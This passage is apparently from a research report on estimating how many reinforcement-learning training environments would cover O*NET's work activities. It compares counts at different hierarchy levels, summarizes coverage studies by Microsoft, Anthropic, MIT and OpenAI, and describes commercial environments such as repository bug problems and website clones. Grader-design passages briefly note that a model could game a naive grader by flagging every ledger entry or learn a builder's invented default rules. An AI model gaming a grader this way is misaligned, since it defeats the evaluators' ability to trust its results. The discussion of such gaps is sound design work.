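| Loan officers | 2 | Update loan files; choose accounts to write off | Files |
| Appraisers and assessors of real estate | 2 | Examine a property's income and costs; identify owners of taxable property | Files, plus a property register for the owners |
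| Fundraisers and fundraising managers | 2 | Research the wealth and past gifts of possible donors | Outside sources to search |
| Credit analysts; credit authorizers, checkers and clerks | 2 | Pick out overdue accounts for collection | Files |
| Tax preparers | 1 | Work out which tax forms are necessary | Files |
| Compliance officers | 1 | Gather information about eligibility or liability | Files |
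| Claims adjusters | 1 | Review bills to control legal costs | Files |
| Credit counselors | 1 | Trace missing checks and held funds | Bank records to search |
| Financial examiners | 1 | Inspect cash reserves, collateral and securities | Possibly a physical inspection |
| Insurance appraisers, auto damage | 1 | Agree on repair costs with a garage | Somebody to negotiate with |

By this judgment, 16 of the 23 statements could share one simulated office with a spreadsheet, an accounting program and a folder of documents. The builder would mostly change the files, supplying a company's ledger for the accountant, tax returns for the revenue agent and customer accounts for the credit analyst. Five more statements require searching court records, property registers or other outside sources. These could be databases in the same office, although building convincing ones would take a fair amount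 of work. The car appraiser needs a garage owner who argues back, and a second language model could play that role. Part of the financial examiner's work may be impossible to simulate in software.

One kind of grader wouldn't be enough, even for the 16 activities that need only files. Reconciling accounts is easy to grade. A builder could invent a ledger of 400 entries, alter six of them, and have a program compare the model's list of discrepancies with the six. The program must also deduct points for false alarms, or a model could get full marks by listing all 400. The same method would work for overdue accounts and for tax deductions that the law doesn't allow.

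It wouldn't work for an accountant who judges whether an accounting system is efficient, or for a revenue agent who decides how far to audit a taxpayer. Competent people could disagree about both, so the grader would need a rubric and probably a language model to apply it. These tasks don't need a separate environment, because each training problem has its own grader. One environment is a reasonable approximation for this DWA if it is large and has many kinds of file and at least two kinds of grader.

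### A test with "Analyze business or financial data"

This DWA has 26 statements, including the accountant's statement about accounting records. Singulariki counts 14 occupations, but the statements come from 16. (Its count leaves out online merchants and financial quantitative analysts.)

Some of the work has little in common with accountancy. An online merchant analyzes visits to a website. A business continuity planner checks corporate intelligence for signs of threats to people and buildings. A data scientist applies feature selection algorithms, which choose the variables for a statistical model. A logistician works out what a system will cost over its lifetime. These four workers would need website statistics, intelligence reports, programming tools and engineering data.

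The other 22 statements are more alike than the list of occupations suggests. Credit analysts assess loans, cost estimators collect past costs, budget analysts match one set of funds with another, and fraud examiners look for irregularities in bills. Most of this work would need only a spreadsheet and the right files, and the simulated office from the first test already has a spreadsheet.

The criteria for success vary much more than the software does. A program can check the budget analyst's matching against a right answer, and it can score the data scientist's statistical model by how well it predicts data it hasn't seen. There is no answer key for the solutions a management analyst develops for an organization's problems, or for the remedies a financial analyst recommends for a failing company.

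Credit analysis is harder still, because nobody knows how good a judgment was until the borrower repays or defaults. A builder could use old loans with known outcomes if a bank would share the records. Invented loans don't require a bank's records, but the builder has to write the rules that decide which borrowers default, and the model may learn those rules instead of how to judge credit. Old market data is easier to get than loan records, but a language model's training data may already include what happened to the prices.

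The DWA's name also covers only part of some task statements. The management analyst has to analyze data and then "develop solutions or alternative methods of proceeding", which is probably the harder half. *Where can AI be used?* (2026), which breaks O*NET's descriptions into smaller pieces, notes that tasks and DWAs often combine several activities. An environment designed from the name alone could leave out half of such a task, and the developer could still count the DWA as covered.

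### What a DWA leaves open

In both tests, the DWA specifies roughly an action and its object, such as examining financial records or analyzing business data. Even these describe some tasks only loosely, since a fundraiser researching donors is doing something closer to detective work, and the car appraiser is negotiating.

The DWA doesn't specify the tools, the records, the rules that the worker applies to them, or who decides whether the work is good enough. For accountants alone, O*NET OnLine lists 22 tax preparation programs and 56 programs for financial analysis. A revenue agent follows tax law, while a loan officer follows the bank's policy. The person judging the work may be a supervisor, a client or, for the car appraiser, the garage that has to accept the price.

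A detailed work activity (DWA) specifies an action and an object, which the prompt usually states. The tools and records make up the environment, and the rules go into the grader or into documents that the model has to read. A DWA therefore describes a family of prompts better than it describes a simulated setting. It could help a developer decide which training problems to write for an existing setting, but it gives little help with deciding how many settings to build.

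DWAs also make it harder to remove physical work from the count, because one DWA can contain both physical and digital tasks. "Examine financial records" is almost entirely digital, but it includes a task in which financial examiners inspect cash and collateral. Tomei and Klein Teeselink's physical gate rejects 44% of task statements. It would probably remove less than 44% of DWAs if one digital statement were enough to keep a DWA. Requiring every statement to be digital would remove more DWAs, including some that are mostly office work.

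A count of 2,087 environments could be too low or too high. The second DWA probably needs several settings, which would make the count too low. But one simulated office could cover most of the work in both DWAs, as well as the loan agreements and budget estimates under "Verify accuracy of financial information", which would make it too high. These three DWAs may be unusually easy to combine because they all come from finance, where much of the work is reading documents and filling in spreadsheets. DWAs in nursing or machine repair might have much less in common.

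## One environment per intermediate or generalized work activity

Counting by intermediate work activity (IWA) gives 332 environments, and counting by generalized work activity (GWA) gives 41. Each environment would have to cover much more work than one at a lower level. An average IWA contains 57 to 73 task statements, depending on how often a statement's detailed work activities (DWAs) fall under different IWAs. An average GWA contains about 460 to 590.

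Researchers mostly use these two levels to sort existing material, such as chatbot conversations or test problems. Their results show how well the categories work as labels, but not whether anyone could build an environment for each one.

### Why Microsoft's researchers chose IWAs

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied which occupations could make use of a chatbot. They used about 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and in the other half, the user had clicked a thumbs up or thumbs down.

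Tomlinson and colleagues chose IWAs for "balancing enough specificity with cross-occupational generality". Anthropic and Google had matched conversations with their own chatbots to task statements, which they thought made it harder to see abilities that many occupations share. Matching a conversation to a task statement also requires information that the conversation may not contain. If somebody asks a chatbot to tidy up a report, the conversation may not show whether they are an engineer or a chief executive, but the IWA "Edit written materials or documents" fits both. According to *Where can AI be used?*, OpenAI matched about a million ChatGPT conversations to IWAs, then reported the totals by GWA, which is a broader level.

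Tomlinson and colleagues labelled each conversation with intermediate work activities (IWAs) in two stages. First, GPT-4o summarized what the user wanted and what the chatbot did, wording both summaries like IWAs, and a program ranked all 332 IWAs by similarity to each summary. GPT-4o then went down each ranking, 20 IWAs at a time, and decided which ones applied. On average, a conversation matched about three IWAs for the user's goal and six for the chatbot's action.

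People mostly used Copilot to learn, communicate, explain and write. It did well at writing and explaining but worse at data analysis and making images, although models have improved a lot since 2024. Tomlinson and colleagues counted an IWA as covered if it made up at least 0.05% of activity, or roughly 50 conversations in the random sample. By that standard, users' goals covered 127 of the 332 IWAs and the chatbot's actions covered 87.

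*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same method to 105,000 conversations with Microsoft's workplace chatbot from February 2026 and found 169 IWAs above the same threshold. This figure seems to combine goals and actions, so it can't be compared directly with either earlier figure. A second sample, half the size and drawn from companies in three industries, had 178 IWAs above the threshold.

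### How far people agree on the labels

Three researchers on Tomlinson's team independently labelled 195 conversations to check GPT-4o's labels. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On the 100 conversations held out for the final test, kappa averaged about 0.51 between researchers and about 0.40 between researchers and GPT-4o.

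The raw agreement rate of well over 90% isn't very informative, because only a few per cent of the possible labels applied. Somebody who rejected every IWA would also have agreed with a careful labeller more than 90% of the time.

Tomlinson and colleagues blame the moderate kappas on unclear boundaries between IWAs, since it was often easy to argue both that a label applied and that it didn't. They had expected the task to be hard, and they note that two annotators in a study of ChatGPT conversations reached a kappa of only 0.27 on a similar task. Some inconsistency is tolerable for their purposes because labeling errors partly cancel out over 100,000 conversations. It would be a bigger problem for a developer with one environment per IWA, because if two careful people can't agree on which IWA a piece of work belongs to, they also can't agree on which environment should contain it or whether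 that environment already exists.

### Why a good label can be a poor plan for an environment

A label describes what a conversation is about, but an environment has to contain whatever the model acts on. For example, "Purchase goods or services" appears 118 times as often among users' goals as among Copilot's actions, presumably because people asked for advice on what to buy and then bought it themselves. A conversation about laptops can get this label without involving a shop, a payment system or delivery, all of which an environment would need to train a model to buy a laptop.

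The same thing happens with physical work. "Perform athletic activities" passes the 0.05% threshold for users' goals, so by this measure a text chatbot covers it. That is reasonable for judging whether AI can help somebody plan a training run, but it would be a poor reason to mark athletics as covered in a list of environments.

A single conversation can also correspond to two different environments. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help with a faulty computer. The user's IWA is "Resolve computer problems", while the chatbot's is "Advise others on the design or use of technologies". To train a model, a builder would need a broken computer that the model can repair for the first IWA, and a simulated user who describes the fault, misunderstands some of the advice and reports what happened for the second. In 40% of the conversations, the user's goal and the chatbot's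 action had no IWA in common.

Like DWAs, IWAs such as "Provide general assistance" can combine physical and digital work. Tomlinson and colleagues had to use the task statements to separate the two. They used GPT-5 to mark which of 18,796 statements require touching or moving something, then reduced the weight of the IWAs accordingly.

The largest difficulty is that one conversation may show only a small part of an IWA. So Tomlinson and colleagues had GPT-4o rate, on a six-point scale, how much of the IWA's work the chatbot could handle with the ability it showed in the conversation. They warned it that "the IWA might encompass many more subtasks than represented in this conversation". The ratings are noisy and differ from human ratings by slightly more than one point on average.

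Even so, they change the results considerably. For interpreters and translators, IWAs that count as covered make up 98% of the work, weighted by importance. But Copilot showed it could handle at least a moderate share of the IWA in only 57% of the relevant conversations. After also allowing for conversations in which Copilot failed to finish the job, Tomlinson and colleagues give the occupation a score of 0.49, which is the highest of any occupation but half of what coverage alone would suggest.

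### How much of the GWA list existing tests cover

Wang and colleagues applied the broadest level to 43 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for testing models. The benchmarks contain 72,342 problems in total. Each benchmark had to have an interactive setting, such as a web browser or a desktop, and at least some problems that resemble work. The settings are therefore similar to training environments, although they are meant to measure models.

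GPT-5 read the instructions for each problem and matched the problem to entries in two lists. One was O*NET's 23 job families, which are groups of occupations such as legal work or management. The other was the 41 GWAs, which Wang and colleagues call skills. An entry counted as covered if at least one problem matched it.

The benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the job families and 85.4% of the GWAs. Wang and colleagues don't state the counts, but the percentages match 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 GWAs. All their percentages for job families are multiples of 1/23. Their percentages for GWAs are multiples of 1/41, except for three benchmarks at 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%. Those three are multiples of 1/9, and O*NET sorts the 41 GWAs into nine larger groups, so Wang and colleagues may have mistakenly counted groups instead of GWAs for these benchmarks.

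The list with more entries has higher coverage, so the number of entries can't fully explain the difference. Wang and colleagues point out that a problem from a single occupation can involve several activities. A problem about a company's accounts might require a model to find information, analyze it and write a report, which adds three GWAs but perhaps only one job family. In their data, about a third of problems involve more than three GWAs, while only 8.5% involve more than three job families.

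Benchmarks and generalized work activities (GWAs) don't match one to one. Each of the 43 benchmarks involves at least two of the 41 GWAs. WebShop, a simulated online shop with 12,251 problems, involves five. TheAgentCompany, which simulates a small software company and has only 175 problems, involves 23. Assigning one environment to each GWA would separate activities that existing benchmarks already combine.

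GPT-5 labelled a sample of 10,288 of the problems, or about 14%, because Wang and colleagues stopped sampling a large benchmark once new problems added little coverage. The totals could therefore leave out a few rare activities.

Labelling errors probably matter more. In the main text, Wang and colleagues report that two human annotators checked 90 examples and agreed with the model about 91% of the time on job families and 89% on work activities. An appendix instead describes three annotators checking 20 examples from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93% respectively. The two accounts differ in method and results, but both suggest that around one label in ten is open to dispute.

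That would be a good result for estimating how common an activity is. It is less reassuring for coverage, because one mistaken label is enough to mark a GWA as covered, and with 10,288 problems there are many chances for a mistake. Counts and colleagues use the 0.05% threshold to reduce the effect of false matches, while Wang and colleagues use no threshold.

Coverage also doesn't measure how evenly the problems are spread. Of the examples that Wang and colleagues matched to job families, 0.3% are in legal work and 1.4% are in management, although they classify 70% of legal work and 88% of management work as digital. Both families would count as covered, just as computing does with its thousands of programming problems.

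The problems concentrate heavily on two GWAs, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers". Wang and colleagues contrast this with the two activities' small shares of employment, 3.1% and 2.4%. The contrast is weaker than it looks because they divide each occupation's employment among the activities according to O*NET's importance ratings, and O*NET rates nearly every occupation on all 41. If the shares add up to 100%, the average GWA gets 2.4%, so these two are average or above. The more serious finding is that the benchmarks rarely involve interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs.

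### GDPval, a test designed for broad coverage

Most of the 43 benchmarks were never meant to represent the whole economy. In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) set out to represent its office work. They started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its O*NET tasks as digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. They selected 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

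People who work in these occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, then wrote problems based on their own work. Each problem is a request for a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a report or a set of slides, and often includes reference files. An expert would need about seven hours on average to complete one. The writers matched their requests to O*NET's task statements so that the full set would cover most of the work activities in each occupation.

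The full set has 1,320 problems, or 30 per occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, or five per occupation. Another expert in the occupation grades each attempt by comparing it with a human's work, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour. This is manageable for a test but far too slow for training, in which a model might make dozens of attempts at every problem.

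Wang and colleagues find that the 220 public problems cover 24 of the 41 generalized work activities (58.5%), the highest share for any single benchmark. Patwardhan and colleagues count 26. They also count task statements, so their results show how coverage by the same 220 problems differs between the two levels.

| List | Entries touched | Entries in the list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWAs | 26 | 41 | 63.4% |
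| Task statements, as Patwardhan and colleagues count them | 208 | 1,470 | 14.1% |
| All task statements in release 31.0 | 208 | 18,838 | 1.1% |

Patwardhan and colleagues label the 1,470 tasks as the total in O*NET, but O*NET has more than ten times as many task statements. The figure is probably the total for GDPval's 44 occupations, or about 33 per occupation. The comparison in the last row is rough because they used an older O*NET release.

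Somebody who read only the figure for GWAs would probably think the job was more than half done.

GDPval also shows that a benchmark may count an activity as covered while testing little of it. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on proprietary software, personal data or communication between people. They also put all the necessary context into the prompt, whereas an employee often has to find out what a request means. When they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. So a problem could count towards "Getting Information" even though the prompt already supplied most of the information.

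### Why coverage rises with the level

A simple calculation shows how strongly the choice of level affects coverage. Suppose a developer picks 1% of O*NET's task statements at random, about 188 of them, and writes one training problem for each. A category with n statements remains untouched only if the developer happens to miss all of them, so the chance of touching it is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The table uses the average number of statements at each level, found by dividing 18,838 by the number of entries.

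| Level | Statements per entry | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements | 1 | 1% |
| DWAs | 9 | 9% |
| IWAs | 57 | 44% |
| GWAs | 459 | 99% |

With fewer than 200 training problems, the developer could expect to cover nearly every GWA while leaving 99% of the task statements untouched.

Real coverage rises less steeply because developers don't pick work at random. GDPval covers slightly more statements than this imaginary developer but only 63% of the GWAs, since office work rarely involves operating vehicles or repairing machines. Coverage could fall at a broader level if all the problems belonged to one very large category. This is unlikely when a developer is trying to cover many kinds of work, so coverage will nearly always look higher at the broader level.

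Coverage also depends on the threshold for counting an IWA as covered. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated the share of workers who have at least half of their work in covered IWAs. That share is close to zero if an IWA needs 1% of chatbot activity to count, and close to 100% if it needs 0.01%. They concluded that comparisons between occupations mean more than any absolute figure. A coverage figure for environments has the same weakness, so developers who publish one should give both the O*NET level and the minimum number of problems an entry needs to count.

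Even a sensible minimum wouldn't show that a model has learned the activity. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, but that problem still adds to coverage. From a useful problem, it may learn only one version of the work. A model that has practised checking ledgers against accounting rules has practised only part of the GWA for judging compliance with standards, which also includes inspecting buildings. An average GWA has about 460 statements, so one problem is very weak evidence about the rest.

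### The case for broad levels

The best argument for IWAs and GWAs is that they may name abilities that recur in most jobs. A lawyer, a nurse and a supermarket buyer all have to find information, judge whether it is reliable and explain it to others. If a model learns to do these things well in general, it may need only a little practice with each profession's documents. Training it separately on thousands of task statements would then repeat the same lesson many times.

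Some of the evidence is consistent with this. Tomlinson and colleagues found that most occupations include some work that a chatbot can help with, because most jobs involve creating, processing or communicating information. In the first month of their data, 20 of the 332 IWAs accounted for 75% of Copilot users' goals, and in the last month 28 did. A developer who wanted to help with most of those goals could have started with fewer than 30 activities.

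But people give a chatbot the work they expect it to do well, so these figures could underestimate the variety of work in the economy. The rise from 20 to 28 in nine months suggests that they did underestimate it. The concentration also shows that many people do work with the same label, but that work may require different abilities. Finding a precedent for a court case and finding the cause of a patient's fever are both ways of getting information, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other. Knowing how often this happens requires evidence on transfer.

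Even if a GWA names a single ability, one environment may be the wrong way to teach it. A model that always finds information in the same simulated office could learn where that office keeps its files. To learn to search in general, it would probably need practice in many settings, with information missing, out of date or hidden in unexpected places. The GWA would then appear in dozens of environments, and each would train several other GWAs.

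GDPval is a fairly clear example of one environment covering many GWAs. Patwardhan and colleagues gave OpenAI's models the same preinstalled software for every occupation, mostly programming packages and an office suite, and changed the request and the files. If an environment is defined by its states, actions and transition rules, that is close to a single environment for problems that touch 26 GWAs. The shared setup works partly because they excluded tasks that need proprietary software or other people, so GDPval doesn't show that one environment would be enough to train a model for these jobs.

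Broad levels are more useful as a checklist for a whole collection of environments. An activity with no problems is a definite gap in the collection, although a single problem is little evidence of what a model can do. Counts and colleagues found that consulting employees did not use Copilot for almost half of their work activities, even at companies chosen because they use it heavily. A developer who found similar gaps in a set of environments, such as no problem that requires negotiation, would know what kind of work to add next. The developer would still need the task statements to decide who is negotiating, over what, and with which documents.

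## Other ways of grouping and splitting O*NET tasks

Two groups of researchers have built their own hierarchies from O*NET's task statements. *Where can AI be used?*, by a team at MIT and its research alliance in Singapore, splits the statements into smaller activities and arranges those by meaning. Researchers at Anthropic had the company's language model, Claude, sort whole statements into broader groups. An estimator could count each item at one level of either hierarchy as one environment, and the total would differ from the total at any of O*NET's four levels.

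### How the MIT team split compound tasks

The MIT team wanted to know which kinds of work AI products already help with. This was hard to determine because most O*NET task statements describe several activities, such as "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies". A delivery robot might only distribute the supplies, so there is no single answer to whether AI can do the task.

The team therefore divided the statements into atomic activities, which usually consist of a verb and an object. The example becomes "Acquire supplies", "Distribute supplies" and "Store supplies". "Atomic" here means one specific operation, not an indivisible one, and the team accepts that people could divide the same work in many ways. For instance, acquiring supplies could become choosing a supplier, placing an order and paying the bill.

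A language model split 20,950 entries from O*NET release 29.1, which included the names of work activities as well as task statements, into 40,825 verb-object pairs, or about two per entry. Only 15,989 of the pairs were distinct, because many entries share an activity.

The model then chose a definition for each verb from WordNet, a database of English words that records which are synonyms and which are more general than others. This step matters for verbs such as "make", which means creating something in "Make system device lists" but not in "Make customers feel welcome". WordNet's links from specific to general verbs, such as from "walk" to "move", produced 60 separate trees. The model placed these under three top branches:

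- "Act on information", which the team nicknames "Think"
- "Act on physical objects", or "Do"
- "Act with other activities or actors", or "Interact"

Two members of the team then revised the result by hand. For example, WordNet classifies typing as a form of writing, but they moved it because somebody can type numbers or random characters. The team also used suggestions from a language model to place 644 verb meanings that the earlier steps had left out. They corrected 615 cases where a verb's position didn't suit its object, such as "Cut video" being listed under cutting physical things.

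The finished hierarchy has 39,603 entries. More than half are the original O*NET entries, attached at the bottom, and the rest are 15,989 atomic activities and 2,664 more general ones. The median path from top to bottom has nine levels, and the longest has 14. One path runs from "Act on information" through "Create information", "Decide" and "Select" to the atomic activity "Select method", and ends at an O*NET task for choosing how to stain chromosomes so that pairs can be told apart.

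The team lists each O*NET task at the bottom as a place where an atomic activity occurs, not as a child of that activity. In this hierarchy, a child is a kind of its parent, as selecting is a kind of deciding, and normally inherits its parent's properties. Acquiring, distributing and storing supplies is not a kind of acquiring, because acquiring is only one part of it.

### Where AI products fall in the MIT hierarchy

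The team took descriptions of 13,275 AI applications from an online catalogue called There's an AI for That. GPT-5.1 assigned each application to the most specific activity that fully covered its main purpose.

About 92% of the applications fall under "Think", including 58% under "Create information". Another 32% fall under "Interact". The shares exceed 100% because some activities belong to both branches, including "Transfer information", which has 22% of the applications. None fall under "Do", since the catalogue contains only software. The team classified robots separately, and 89% of the 20.8 million robots installed in 2024 fall under "Do", most of which clean floors.

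The applications are also concentrated within "Think". One group under "Create information" has 18% of all applications and contains 222 atomic activities, such as "Create budget". Of these activities, 99 have at least one application. Coverage of this group is 100% if the group counts as one entry and 45% if each atomic activity counts separately. The number of applications in the catalogue rose from 629 in 2021 to 12,399 in 2024, but most of the growth was in kinds of work that already had many applications.

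These figures show where developers have released products, which isn't quite the same as where AI works well. The team's test of the classification was also small, with seven members classifying 30 applications by hand for comparison. The broad pattern would probably hold even with many classification errors, but the shares for individual activities might not.

### The MIT team's criticism of O*NET's hierarchy

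The team's main complaint about O*NET's own levels is that they separate similar activities. For example, O*NET divides six detailed work activities (DWAs) that all involve inspection among three generalized work activities (GWAs). "Inspect equipment to ensure proper functioning" is under the GWA for inspecting equipment, "Inspect operational processes" is under the GWA for monitoring processes, and "Disassemble equipment to inspect for deficiencies" is under "Handling and Moving Objects".

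In all six, a worker perceives something, compares it with a standard and makes a judgment. Someone who wanted to know whether AI can inspect things would have to look in three parts of O*NET's tree. In the MIT hierarchy, all six are under "Inspect", so evidence about one is some evidence about the others.

This criticism is fair if the aim is to predict what AI can do, but O*NET's arrangement may suit an environment builder better. Simulating the disassembly requires a machine with removable parts and rules for what happens when one sticks. Checking that a shipment matches an order might need only a packing list and some photographs. O*NET groups the disassembly with other object-handling work, which would need a similar simulation.

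The MIT team also assumes that a system that can inspect one kind of thing can probably inspect another. The team calls this a hypothesis and leaves testing it to future work.

### How Anthropic's researchers grouped whole tasks

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, matched a million conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. The full list of nearly 20,000 task statements didn't fit in Claude's context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, so they used a tree. Claude chose a broad category, then a narrower one within it, and finally a task.

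Their tree has 12 tasks at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 O*NET tasks at the base. To build it, they used a program that turned each O*NET task statement into 768 numbers representing its meaning, so that similar statements got similar numbers. They divided the statements into groups of about 40 similar ones and had Claude propose broader tasks for each group. Claude then removed duplicates, assigned every statement to the broader task that fitted best, and renamed the broader tasks to match their contents.

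Handa and colleagues needed a tree because of Claude's context window, but they don't say why they built a new one when O*NET's would also have let Claude avoid reading the whole list. One possible reason is that an O*NET task can belong to several DWAs, so there may be more than one route to it. Another is that O*NET's tree requires four choices instead of three, and Claude could make a mistake at each. When the researchers checked 150 conversations by hand, they found Claude's choice acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top level, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the base.

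The number 474 comes largely from the method. Handa and colleagues aimed for the same ratio between each level and the next, so the target for a single middle level is

√(12 × 19,530) ≈ 484

With two middle levels and the same top and base, the targets would have been about 141 and 1,660. The procedure also let Claude miss a target by a wide margin, so 474 doesn't measure how many kinds of work exist.

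Handa and colleagues also tried a second method, grouping similar conversations first and then matching each group to a task. The two methods agreed closely on the share of use in each broad occupational category, with a correlation of at least 0.95, but for individual tasks the correlation fell as low as 0.47. The samples covered different dates and excluded different conversations, which may explain part of the disagreement. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to O*NET tasks that are nearly the same, such as troubleshooting network problems and performing initial debugging.

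Anthropic's later reports keep the O*NET tasks but add other groupings. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives usage data by O*NET task and by categories built from the conversations themselves. The next edition (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) also uses both. It found more than 3,000 different O*NET tasks in Claude conversations, with the ten most common accounting for 24% of the sample.

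In its June report, Anthropic (2026) also sorted conversations by what Claude produced, using more than 30 categories such as explanations, documents and apps. It still matched conversations to O*NET tasks to compare occupations and wages. The new categories could help somebody design graders, because a grader has to check a particular kind of output. They give less information about the setting, since a report on a company's accounts and a report on a clinical trial are both documents.

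### The accountant's task in both hierarchies

The accountant's statement about accounting records combines three verbs (prepare, examine and analyze) with three objects (accounting records, financial statements and other financial reports), which could make nine pairs. Its stated purpose, to assess accuracy, completeness and conformance to standards, could add three more activities. The MIT team's method might therefore split this statement into as many as 12 atomic activities, compared with an average of two per O*NET entry.

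These activities would probably fall in several parts of the hierarchy. "Analyze" is under "Create information", and preparing a financial statement probably belongs there too. Examining one might be closer to "Inspect". An accountant does all of these with the same ledger, often in one sitting, so a single training problem could include all of them.

Splitting the statement could also make the work harder to grade. "Examine financial statements" gives a grader nothing to check, because the result of the examination is the assessment. A builder can see from the full statement what the accountant is looking for.

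In Anthropic's hierarchy, the statement would stay whole, as one base-level task. The top-level task above it is probably the one for business management, finance and customer service, which accounts for about 15% of conversations. The middle-level task that would include accounting is harder to guess, because the common ones that Handa and colleagues describe are mostly about software, publishing, marketing and tutoring.

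### Whether either grouping follows what an environment must simulate

The MIT hierarchy's top branches help a builder see what an environment needs. Work under "Think" mostly needs files and software, work under "Do" needs simulated objects that behave realistically, and much of the work under "Interact" needs someone to respond.

Further down, the hierarchy groups activities mainly by verb, which is a poor guide to the setting. The three activities with supplies are in different parts of the hierarchy, although one simulated warehouse could hold them all. "Select method" includes both the work with chromosomes and a task for selecting methods to evaluate data warehouses, which would share almost nothing in a simulation.

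Grouping the same atomic activities by object often works better. It would put the three activities with supplies in one group and most of the accountant's work on financial statements in another. It wouldn't help with "Select method", because a method can belong to any setting.

Anthropic's hierarchy groups tasks by comparing whole sentences, so it reflects the subject matter as well as the verb. Statements about accounting probably end up near each other whether they involve preparing records or examining them. One of Claude's broader tasks, "Develop and maintain software applications and websites", covers work that could share a set of code repositories. But "Program and debug computer systems and machinery" combines work on software with work on machines, and an environment for one might be of little use for the other.

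Another option is to group tasks by who does them. Wang and colleagues arrange O*NET's tasks by job family and then by occupation, so preparing adjusting journal entries falls under accountants, within business and financial operations. This keeps together tasks that use the same software and records, but it separates accountants from budget analysts, who could often work in the same simulated office.

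### How the choice of hierarchy changes the count

An estimator who isn't limited to O*NET's levels can choose from many more counts.

| Possible unit | Entries | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Top branches | 3 | *Where can AI be used?* |
| Top-level tasks | 12 | Handa and colleagues |
| GWAs | 41 | O*NET |
| Fourth-level activities, such as "Decide" and "Buy" | 69 | *Where can AI be used?* |
| Intermediate work activities (IWAs) | 332 | O*NET |
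| Middle-level tasks | 474 | Handa and colleagues |
| Verbs with a type of object, such as "Select (Information)" | 1,551 | *Where can AI be used?* |
| DWAs | 2,087 | O*NET |
| Atomic activities | 15,989 | *Where can AI be used?* |
| Task statements | 18,838 | O*NET |
| Atomic activities, counting every occurrence | 40,825 | *Where can AI be used?* |

Smaller units don't always give a higher count. The MIT team lists fewer atomic activities than O*NET has task statements, because it counts an activity such as "Acquire supplies" once, however many occupations do it. Counting every occurrence gives more than twice as many entries as there are task statements, but some of the extra entries come from the names of O*NET's broader activities and repeat the same work.

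O*NET's DWAs were meant to help people move between occupations, the MIT hierarchy to predict where AI can be used, and Anthropic's hierarchy to help a model find the right label. A count of environments based on any of these lists therefore depends on decisions made for other purposes. For example, switching from IWAs to Anthropic's middle-level tasks would raise the estimate by 43%, from 332 environments to 474, mainly because Handa and colleagues wanted a tree with three levels and 12 tasks at the top.

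## What is built and sold as one environment

Companies already build environments and sell them to AI laboratories, so another way to choose a unit is to take what they deliver as one environment and work out how much of O*NET it covers. The smallest products contain a single software bug, and the largest contain a whole company with its records.

### A code repository with one bug

The simplest product is a frozen code repository with one bug to fix. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that makes these problems in bulk. It starts with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from GitHub and keeps those that the project accepted, that described the problem well, and that added or altered tests. A language model then works out how to install each project,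 and the pipeline runs the tests with and without the accepted change. It keeps a problem only if at least one test fails without the change, all the failing tests pass with it, and no other test breaks. This leaves 21,336 problems, about 5% of the original pull requests.

One O*NET task statement for software developers covers modifying existing software to correct errors, adapt it to new hardware or improve its performance. A repository problem is a small fraction of that work. Epoch AI notes that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of the same kind, in under an hour. If each repository problem counts as an environment, SWE-rebench alone has more environments than O*NET has task statements, and most of those environments probably fall under one or two statements.

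One installed copy of a repository can hold many problems, just as a spreadsheet clone can. Kourabi and Patel also describe SWE-smith, which installs the latest version of a project once and then damages it in many ways. A language model can put subtle errors into working functions, or a simple program can swap the branches of a condition or remove a loop. The builder keeps every change that breaks at least one test.

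### A clone of a website or a spreadsheet program

Environment companies hire developers overseas to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, according to Kourabi and Patel, and laboratories train models to use the copies. Chakra Labs' *RL Environments are Worthless* points out that the real sites would be hard to train on because their shops and menus keep changing. A grader that expects a particular answer would soon mark correct attempts as wrong.

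O*NET describes occupations, so it doesn't cover much of what a model does on these sites, such as ordering dinner, which people mostly do for themselves. One of Barber and Denain's examples is an Airbnb clone in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. That is somewhat closer to a job, since secretaries and travel agents do similar searches for other people. Another example, a clone of the Bloomberg terminal that financial professionals use for data, is closer still. The model might have to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies, which would be a small part of several task statements under the detailed work activity (DWA) "Analyze business or financial data".

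A spreadsheet clone covers much more work. It could hold problems for most of the statements under that DWA and under "Examine financial records", as well as problems involving a ward manager's staff rota or a warehouse's stock list. The two financial DWAs belong to different generalized work activities (GWAs), so this one piece of software spans more than one category even at O*NET's broadest level. But the work often needs more than a spreadsheet. An accountant who reconciles payroll records also needs the payroll system they came from.

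An ordinary desktop computer with several programs covers an even wider range of work. Scale AI's *RL Environments*, a product page, advertises a set of 1,000 problems for this kind of desktop in 11 domains, including engineering, design, and finance and accounting. Occupations in these domains are far apart in O*NET, but their problems can share an operating system and office software.

Some of the website clones that a laboratory owns may be unusable. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many builders have a language model write a buggy copy of a website, and that a large number of these environments are useless.

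### A replica of a complex product

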